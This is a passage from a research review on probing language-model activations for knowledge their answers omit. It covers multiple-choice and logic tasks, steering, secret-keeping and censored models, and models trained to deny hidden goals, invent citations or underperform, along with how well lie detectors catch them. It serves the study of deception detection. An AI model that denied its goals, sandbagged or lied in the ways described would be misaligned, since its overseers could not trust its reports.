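| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | 0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

The gap between internal and external scores nearly disappears on most tests of factual knowledge, although Gekhman and colleagues found large gaps on factual questions. Differences in test format probably explain much of this disagreement. A multiple-choice prompt includes the right answer, so a model that can recognize it can also choose it.

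The gaps are largest on tests with a particular policy about what counts as a good answer. In about half of the BBQ questions, the passage gives too little information and the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Unlike Llama, the probe was trained on BBQ's answer key, so it could learn how often "undetermined" is right. Adding a constant to Llama's logit for the "undetermined" option might close much of the gap without using activations.

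A disagreement between the knowledge probe and the model doesn't show which is right. On GSM8K, the probe and Qwen chose different options on about 40% of questions, but the probe's accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points higher. On TruthfulQA, they disagreed on 38% of questions, and the probe's accuracy was 21.3 points higher. This implies that the probe was right and Qwen wrong on between 21% and 30% of all TruthfulQA questions, while Qwen was right and the probe wrong on at most about 8%.

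### Realigning the two probes

Park and colleagues then changed the activations so that the model's choice would follow the knowledge probe. Let k be the knowledge probe's scores for the options, p the prediction probe's scores, and W the matrix of the prediction probe's weights. Their method, KAPPA, replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

KAPPA applies the smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe's scores equal k. Suppose h = (3, 1) and there is only one score to adjust, which the prediction probe computes as twice the second entry. That score is 2. If the knowledge probe's score is 6, KAPPA changes h to (3, 3), which raises the prediction score to 6 and leaves the first entry unchanged. Two further settings can strengthen the adjustment.

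The researchers applied KAPPA in one, three or six consecutive layers. With six layers, accuracy on TruthfulQA changed as follows.

| Model | Before | After | Knowledge probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 61.4% | 78.7% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% | 43% |

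The experiment shows that changing activations along the prediction probe's directions changes the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge probe found the model's own knowledge, because KAPPA writes the probe's output into the activations whether or not that output reflects what the model knows. Scores from a classifier that uses only the question text might also raise accuracy if KAPPA inserted them in the same way. Comparing the two gains in accuracy would show how much the knowledge probe's gain depends on information from the model's activations.

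Some results suggest that the probes learned more than patterns specific to one test. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement between the model and the knowledge probe on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points, even though the two tests have different numbers of answer options and label them differently. But most transfers between tests had limited success, and models score well on both TruthfulQA and BBQ by resisting a tempting answer.

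KAPPA had little effect when Qwen2.5-7B answered without a list of options. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The unmodified model scored only 47.8% on GSM8K when it had to pick an option. Without options, it could presumably work through the problems in writing, which helped far more than the 2.5 points gained by using the probe on its activations.

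### Larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the K comparison on a much larger model or with a trained predictor of the logits. The closest evidence on model size is mixed. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap on TruthfulQA was 22 points for Qwen3-4B and 14 points for Qwen3-14B.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the public training data of the OLMo 2 family of models to find people and things mentioned in it exactly once. They wrote multiple-choice questions about these and trained linear probes to predict whether the models' answers were correct. The second and third columns show results for these rare subjects, and the last two for the most frequently mentioned ones.

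| Parameters | Accuracy, rare | Probe score, rare | Accuracy, frequent | Probe score, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| 13 billion | 60.9 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 82.8 |
| 32 billion | 68.2 | 84.3 | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Ye and colleagues describe the gap between 84 and 54 as knowledge that the smallest model encodes but fails to express, and report that the gap narrows with scale. They also warn that the two measures are not directly comparable. Accuracy counts right answers among four options, whereas the probe only has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting one score from the other can therefore mislead. On frequent subjects, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy is 20 points above its probe score, which cannot mean that it expresses more than it encodes. On rare subjects, the gap narrows only because the answers improve, since the probe score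 is the same for the smallest and largest models.

Outside researchers have to rely on outputs to study the largest commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of the *Inside-Out* researchers, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text before it in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of those questions reversed the direction of the fact. For example, one question might be where Oasis played its first show, and the reverse would be which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

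GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, models like these recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoded and known facts, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four other tasks. If a model passed each task independently 90% of the time, 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even though the tasks were equally hard. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect should be smaller.

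Comparisons that use the same standard on both sides avoid the problem. Of the facts it had encoded, Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 85% of those from popular Wikipedia pages and 63% of those from unpopular ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, reversing the direction made none of the 13 models noticeably worse, and nine did better. Here too, the models could recognize answers they often failed to produce, and the researchers established this without a probe.

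## Experiments on tasks with exactly known answers

Studies of factual questions have two weaknesses that a better probe can't fix. Somebody has to grade each answer, and graders make mistakes, as Gekhman and colleagues found when they checked their labels. The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is right, so a probe may succeed by detecting clues that any reader could see.

Logic problems and look-up tasks avoid both weaknesses. Researchers generate each question with a rule that also determines its correct answer, so they don't need a grader. If the model must answer in one word, a probe can't exploit the answer's length or style. The final state, the logits and the answer then also come from a single step of the computation, which makes it easier to find where information about the truth is lost.

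### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 600 million parameters, whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. They used 600 valid conclusions, covering 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas, and paired each with an invalid conclusion that differed by one edit. In 527 pairs, the edit added or removed a negation. In the others, it replaced part of the conclusion with something else from the premises or exchanged two parts of the sentence.

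The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe of its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. For each of the 30 structures, the researchers trained the probe on the other 29 and tested it on that one. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

The margin between the YES and NO logits ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887 without any training, so most of what the probe detected had reached the logits. The model answered YES every time because every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer changes to NO. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above that point.

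Subtracting one fitted number from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0% on structures not used to fit it. This is about the best that any threshold on the margin can do, since an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 80% if the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the misplaced threshold accounts for 31 of the roughly 40 points between the model and the probe. The other 9 points require information beyond the margin, which the logits of other tokens might supply.

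The correction does not need labels. Half of the conclusions were valid, so the threshold could be placed at the median margin, which also gave 81.0%. The correction does not need activations either, unlike KAPPA, the method Park and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the threshold. Written reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a new threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably added useful computation.

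### Larger models and other prompts

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |
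| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B model's threshold was already in the right place. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free response because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

The probe's net advantage over the 4B model was 1.8 percentage points. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 questions that the model got wrong, but the two overall accuracies imply that it also got about 30 questions wrong that the model got right, so the 63% alone exaggerates the remaining omission.

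Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model whose margins all have the same sign must score 50% when half the correct answers are YES. More informatively, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. But the threshold has to be refitted for each prompt. When two prompts' average margins differed by about two standard deviations, a threshold fitted on one was only 63% to 75% accurate on the other.

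The 0.6B model's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training did not create the problem. Newer models can have similar biases. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "No" on yes/no questions in all the models it tested, though the bias was weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still have extreme preferences, some for yes and some for no.

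The 40% gap on factual questions was a gap in ranking, so a misplaced threshold can't explain it. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in English and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how often a misplaced threshold causes such a gap elsewhere.

### What the probe detected

An invalid conclusion can sound implausible even to someone who has not read the premises. A probe reached an AUC of 0.962 with the premises present and still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed them. For conclusions made invalid by a negation, its AUC without the premises was 0.933. Much of the probe's success therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

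The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles. On those questions, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model had therefore computed something about whether the conclusion followed, but less than the overall AUC of 0.964 suggests.

A second task made false answers as plausible as true ones. An ant started at the origin of a grid and made a series of moves, and the model had to say whether a proposed final position was right. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. As expected, a probe that saw only the proposed position had an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level.

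The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues take these low values as a sign that their method can detect when information is absent, since the model could not follow such long paths without writing. "Nearly absent" would be more accurate, because both AUCs are further from 0.5 than the 0.014 or so that chance alone would typically produce with 1,600 questions.

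On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The threshold explains much less here. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the best threshold would give about 56% accuracy using the margin and 65% using the probe. The model mainly needed a new threshold on logic problems, but on this task it may lose more information before the margin is computed.

A new threshold also failed to fix the reversed ranking mentioned earlier, which the 4B model produced when "B" stood for a valid conclusion, "A" stood for an invalid one, and the options came in one particular order. Accuracy stayed near 50%. A predictor trained on the margin would learn to reverse the ranking, which would raise the AUC from 0.03 to 0.97, so by the log-loss test the model's answers omitted information that its logits contained.

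### Written answers and unreliable labels

Most earlier studies let models write their answers freely, so Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves. Two large models graded the results and agreed at least 99% of the time. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, while a probe on the activations reached 0.818. Adding the activations to the ten features did not improve the prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, and these failures were visible in the text.

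Four measures of the question's difficulty predicted the model's success better than any probe did, even before the model began to answer. A probe's success on written answers is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with such simple predictors, though the activations may still have contained more information than these measures did.

Unreliable labels had made the probe look better. A keyword rule marked 15.7% of answers correct, but the graders accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. With the keyword labels, the probe's AUC was 0.856, close to the 0.870 for the visible features. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and form, so a probe can predict the label from these without detecting whether the answer is right. Testing on new material does not remove this error, because the same rule labels the new answers.

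*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar problem on factual questions. Many studies label answers with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge the meaning instead, several error detectors scored lower. On one set of questions answered by Mistral-7B, AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.669 for EigenScore, a detector based on activations, and from 0.852 to 0.584 for a detector based on output probabilities. Some scores rose with the better labels. Simple measures of answer length often did as well as much more complicated detectors.

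### Remembering which word goes with which

A YES/NO task has only one threshold that can be misplaced, but when there are more possible answers, any of several wrong ones can score higher than the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, each a noun and an action word. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed in every trial, so facts learned in training couldn't help.

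Fourteen models made enough errors to study. On those errors, a linear probe predicted the right action 32% of the time on average, ranging from 8% to 65%. Random guessing among the eight listed actions would be right 12.5% of the time, or about 14% after ruling out the model's own wrong answer.

The probes had detected which action went with which noun, not just which actions were on the list or which came last. The researchers checked this by keeping the list fixed and asking about each noun in turn. A probe whose answer didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight, but the probes were right about half the time.

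The models' output also contained signs of the errors. The researchers built an error detector from the probe's confidence and whether the probe agreed with the model. Its AUC was 0.079 higher than the AUC from using the gap between the model's two highest logits. But it was only 0.025 higher than the AUC from using the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078.

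### Comparing the final state with the logits

In a follow-up study, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the final state contained information that the logits lacked. They used two copies of the model Pythia-1.4B that its developers had published, one saved early in training and one saved late. For each copy, they trained one decoder on the final state and another of the same kind on the logits of 25 possible actions. The test prompts listed six pairs and used wording that neither decoder had seen.

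The third column shows the logit decoder's log loss on the model's errors minus the state decoder's loss on the same errors, so a positive number means the decoder that reads the final state had the lower loss.

| Training step | Errors | Difference in log loss (nats) | 95% interval | Accuracy, state decoder | Accuracy, logit decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
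| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

The late copy showed no detectable advantage for the final state. A probe's success on errors is therefore not enough to show that the logits omitted something. The researchers' two-logit counterexample had already proved this in principle.

But the result is also weak evidence that the logits contained everything. The interval includes advantages of up to 0.16 nats for the final state, more than the 0.102 nats that the activations supplied in the earlier example of a model that always stated 70% confidence. On the errors, neither decoder did much better than guessing among the six listed actions, which would be right 16.7% of the time. The decoders had only about 20 training examples per action and were tested on new wording, which may explain why both did poorly.

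The early copy's result shows that poor fitting was a problem. An ideal decoder of the final state can't do worse than an ideal decoder of the logits, so the 1.8-nat deficit must come from the decoders or from chance, and the interval makes chance an unlikely explanation.

This comparison also left out the middle layers. In separate tests of the late copy, a probe of the final layer identified the right action about 38% of the time, and a probe of the best layer scored about 32 points higher. A linear probe could therefore read the pairs more easily partway through the network than at the end. The decoder comparison cannot show whether the logits kept the information that the final-layer probe missed.

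In another task, six models had to follow the value of a variable through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe could often recover the right one. But the right value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the logits in any of the six models.

### Correcting the answers by steering

Both studies also steered the models. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers shifted the activations toward the probe's choice and away from the model's, then ran the remaining layers. In *Legible Failures*, this raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but Qwen2.5-14B, which already scored 89%, improved by less than one point. Random shifts of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of errors.

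These studies chose a specific target for each question, whereas Roy and colleagues used a single steering direction, which repaired no errors. Steering also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers wrong across the eight models.

Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the experiment at several points in training. They also steered toward the correct answer, which a real user would not know. The table shows the share of errors that each method repaired.

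| Model | Training step | Toward the correct answer | Toward the probe's choice | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Steering toward the probe's choice may have improved because the probe chose better or because the model responded more strongly to steering. When the probe is correct, steering toward its choice and steering toward the correct answer make the same change. The 61-point gap between the two methods for Pythia-1.4B at step 8,000 therefore means that the probe chose wrongly on at least 61% of the model's errors. By the end of training, this minimum had fallen to 25%. Better choices probably explain much of this model's later improvement,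 since steering toward the correct answer already worked well at step 8,000. For Pythia-6.9B, both methods improved greatly, and the totals aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

The repairs also do not show where the unmodified model lost the answer. Steering adds the chosen word to the activations, so it would presumably work just as well if a decoder of the logits had chosen the word.

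### A probe that was right on 74% of errors

In February 2026, Karim and colleagues reported a higher score on a similar task. Their prompts assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, added filler text and asked for the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word 12 times. In a second task, one key received three values in turn, and the model had to give the first. An answer counted as a candidate if it was one of about 50 words.

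The researchers trained linear probes on the final activations of Qwen2.5-3B and tested them on cases where the model had chosen a wrong candidate.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

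Karim and colleagues concluded that the model had encoded the right word but failed to route it to the output. But they did not rule out that the logits also contained it. They compared the probe with the model's top choice and with the 2% expected from guessing among 50 words, but did not train a decoder on the logits. The right word could have been the model's second choice on many of these errors.

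The 2% baseline is also too low, because the prompt assigns only two words in the first task. If the model wrongly names one of them, the other must be right. A probe could succeed by detecting which assigned word the filler did not repeat, without detecting that word's key. In the second task, a random choice among the three assigned values would be right a third of the time, about as often as the probe with 256 filler tokens. Karim and colleagues did not report a test like the one in *Legible Failures*, which kept the list fixed and changed the question.

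They did find that distance mattered. With two keys and 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the repetitions gave the model the answer again, so this result does not show that the final activations contained the answer without them.

Another experiment suggests that some of the failure occurs before the logits. The researchers copied activations from runs with random filler into runs with the misleading filler. Copying the output of a single late attention layer restored up to 36% of the lost margin between the right word and its rival. These layers may therefore sometimes fail to retrieve the right word from earlier in the prompt.

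### A misplaced threshold or missing information?

All three groups found errors on which a linear probe could recover the right answer at least some of the time. None showed that the answer was missing from the full set of logits. They disagree about the likely cause. Villuri and colleagues mainly blame a misplaced threshold, while Karim and colleagues blame a failure to route information to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha's comparison weakens the case for inferring a routing failure from a probe's success, but it is too imprecise to support the threshold explanation.

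Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A single-number correction can fix a consistent preference for YES, but it isn't enough to pick the right word from many. In the late copy of Pythia-1.4B, the right action ranked second on only 43 of 193 errors, so at least two other actions usually ranked above it. In Karim and colleagues' prompts, the repeated word changed from one question to the next, so a fixed correction for each word would not remove the repeated word's advantage.

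In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) measured both kinds of loss in the same experiment. Five models listened to recordings from two collections of emotional speech and chose one of four emotions. On average, their answers were right 47.4% of the time, while linear decoders of the final state were right 75.2% of the time. The researchers also trained linear decoders on the logits of the four options. In all ten combinations of model and collection, these decoders were more accurate than the model's own choice but less accurate than the decoders of the final state.

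The losses varied in size and were largest for a model called Phi-4-MM, which answered correctly 27.9% of the time. A decoder of its four logits reached 35.4%, and a decoder of its final state reached 72.2%. No linear correction of the four logits would have recovered most of that difference. However, the comparison favored the final state, which gave its decoder far more inputs, and the logits of other words might have supplied some of the missing information.

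Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, reported a much larger gap on YES/NO questions than Villuri and colleagues did, including in a model with 72 billion parameters. They used 80 questions whose premises contradicted common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes were right at least 97% of the time in every model, but the models' answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

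A misplaced threshold could explain some of these results, since the 72B model answered YES to 92.5% of the questions when YES was correct for only 47.5%. It can't explain all of them, because Qwen2.5-7B answered YES to 70% and was only 50% accurate. With the same share of YES answers, it would have been 77.5% accurate if its margin had ranked the questions perfectly. Ding and Zhang did not report the margin's AUC, so the size of the remaining loss is unclear.

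The probes' accuracy is also hard to interpret because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the label the probes learned to predict partly matched the form of the question. They wrote further questions to separate the label from the form. On these, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them, although the new questions may also have been easier. Wording also affected answers to the original questions. Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time when it had to choose between two possible directions of cause and effect instead of answering YES or NO.

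Counting tasks show that a model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is among its leading internal candidates. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, and it answered 8. Applying the model's output matrix to its late layers showed that 10 was among the top five candidates, but one layer's feed-forward network had put 8 ahead. Switching off that network changed the wrong answer.

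Linear probes also predicted the number of apples almost perfectly from the first layer onward. But each extra apple made the prompt longer, so the probes may have measured prompt length instead of a count the model could have reported.

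## Models known to withhold what they know

In the logic and look-up experiments, researchers knew the right answer to every question but not whether the model had worked it out. If a probe finds nothing, the model may lack the information or the probe may be too weak to find it. Simulations solve this problem by implanting a signal of known size. The closest equivalent for a real model is to ask about something it demonstrably knows but leaves out of its answers, usually because somebody trained it to. If a method misses these known omissions, its failure to find omissions elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none.

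### Wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of binary questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, the models trained on addition learned to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78, when the name was Bob.

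The model's correct answers for Alice show that it has the knowledge. The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The truth and the model's answer coincide in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either one. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two differ, shows which one it learned. Probes of the middle layers mostly still predicted the truth, while some probes of later layers predicted the model's answer.

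In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.79. Measured against the correct answers, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUC of 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best type of probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When difficulty did not change between training and testing, the figure was 89%.

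The lower figure of 0.53 comes from taking Bob's answers at face value, although consistently wrong answers can also reveal the truth. On questions about squaring numbers, the figure was 0.26, so reversing the scores would have given 0.74, compared with about 0.69 for the best probe. Knowing when to reverse the scores requires labeled examples from Bob's prompts, which the probe did not have. Still, a developer with a few such examples might have learned more from the model's output than from the probe.

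Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector only on Alice's easy questions to flag unusual activations. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. But a text search for the name "Bob" would have separated them perfectly, so this result doesn't show that the detector can find anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

### Models that keep a secret

A quirky model is probably just responding to a name. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, instead trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They extended the idea to three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025):

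- Versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word, such as "gold".
- Other versions of Gemma 2 9B give advice suited to a user of one gender, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, but won't reveal what the instruction is.

On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt included the secret. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a question and its answer. In some trials, the auditor also received clues from the activations, either the words that a middle layer pointed to most strongly or descriptions of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into interpretable components.

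When the questions were ordinary requests, such clues substantially improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Clues taken the same way from the original models generally did not help, so the improvement came from the secrets, not just from the extra text.

The researchers also tried to draw out the secrets missing from the original answers using only text, without access to activations. The most successful of these methods was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of a reply and the model continues it. On direct questions about the secret, prefilling methods let the auditor correctly guess the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Clues from the activations also helped, but less.

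Hardly any method found the secret word when researchers asked the model for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a question without using the word, so its activations may not represent the word then. Even if researchers know that training put a secret into a model's weights, they can't assume that the activations they test represent it.

Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the word and gender models all related to the secrets. This biased the models' activations toward the secrets and made the activation methods look far too effective on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

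*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on AuditBench, a test using 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, the best tools that read only text beat those that read activations. The paper also describes a fairer way to measure a probe's value, similar to conditional probing, in which the same monitor is given the transcript with and without the probe's scores.

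### Censored models

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political facts, so researchers can study withholding without having to train it into a model themselves. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 90 questions about 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B usually answered falsely but sometimes correctly. They graded the answers against over 1,500 facts taken from GPT-4.1 mini's responses and checked by another model.

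The models contained much more information than they usually reported. Across ten answers to each question, the 8B model correctly supplied 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated topics, it supplied 73%. The training examples did not mention the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model.

The researchers then compared ways of detecting the false answers. The simplest was to show the censored model its own answer, presented as another model's, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. But when the researchers instead asked the 8B model whether its last response had contained inaccuracies, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

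They also trained linear probes on 306 pairs of unrelated examples. In each pair, the same statement followed an instruction to be accurate in one example and an instruction to be inaccurate in the other. The probes did worse than the 32B model's judgments of its own answers and about as well as the 8B model's. The probes' main advantage was that they needed less compute, because the model did not have to generate another response. The study did not test whether combining a probe with the model's own judgment would work better than that judgment alone.

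Newer probes do better on the same questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. On answers to the 90 political questions, all four types of probe had AUCs of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. These were easy cases, because the researchers used only answers that a judge, a version of Claude, considered almost certainly false or almost certainly true based on the text. Such a probe may add nothing to the answer for readers who know the history. It would mainly help someone who has neither that knowledge nor access to an uncensored model.

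Withholding that arises in ordinary development may also respond differently to the same methods. One form of prefilling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This worked very well on two of the three kinds of planted secret, but the censored models responded less honestly with it than when asked the question directly. The two studies used different models, so this difference is only suggestive. Censorship is also a special case, because the developers intended it and limited it to particular topics.

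### Denying a hidden goal

A model that states a falsehood is withholding the truth only if it knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly hid. For example, one secret-keeping model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

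Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, for which there is better evidence of hidden beliefs. Some invent citations or underperform at mathematics and deny it when asked. The hidden beliefs appear in the models' written reasoning but not in their answers. The beliefs also affect new tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is a woman used the feminine form "je suis allée". In 78% of such tests, the models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they were trained to believe the user has.

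The researchers tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The "Apollo" probe, based on a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads activations across the answer. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads them at the model's reply to a question about whether it lied. The third detector uses only the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. The table compares the detectors' median results on models prompted to lie and on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

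| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Tests on lies that come from a prompt evidently don't predict well how a detector will do on lies that come from training. Part of the drop is due to the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, so with 1% false alarms it would have caught only about 5% of the lies.

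Another model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favored this model because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. If the output view includes the reasoning, these models withhold very little.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, had a median AUC of 0.908. They asked each model whether it had a particular goal and, after it said no, asked whether that answer was truthful. The probe compared the activations for the replies "Yes" and "No".

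The model's output did just as well. The researchers subtracted the log probability of the reply that stood by the denial from that of the reply that admitted the lie, and this difference had a median AUC of 0.913. As with the similar margin in the YES/NO experiments, a developer who can see the logits could often use it to rank the denials without a probe. Testing whether the probe adds anything would require a predictor that receives both scores.

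The researchers found a similar pattern when they used a hint to pressure models into changing their answers to multiple-choice questions. The models had given the same answer in all ten earlier attempts, which is good evidence that they believed it. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the probe and the margin had AUCs close to 1.

The eighth model shows how hard it is to be sure that a model is withholding a belief. It was trained to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe was correct not to flag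 those denials, but the rate would be just as low if they were lies that the probe missed.

### Deliberate underperformance

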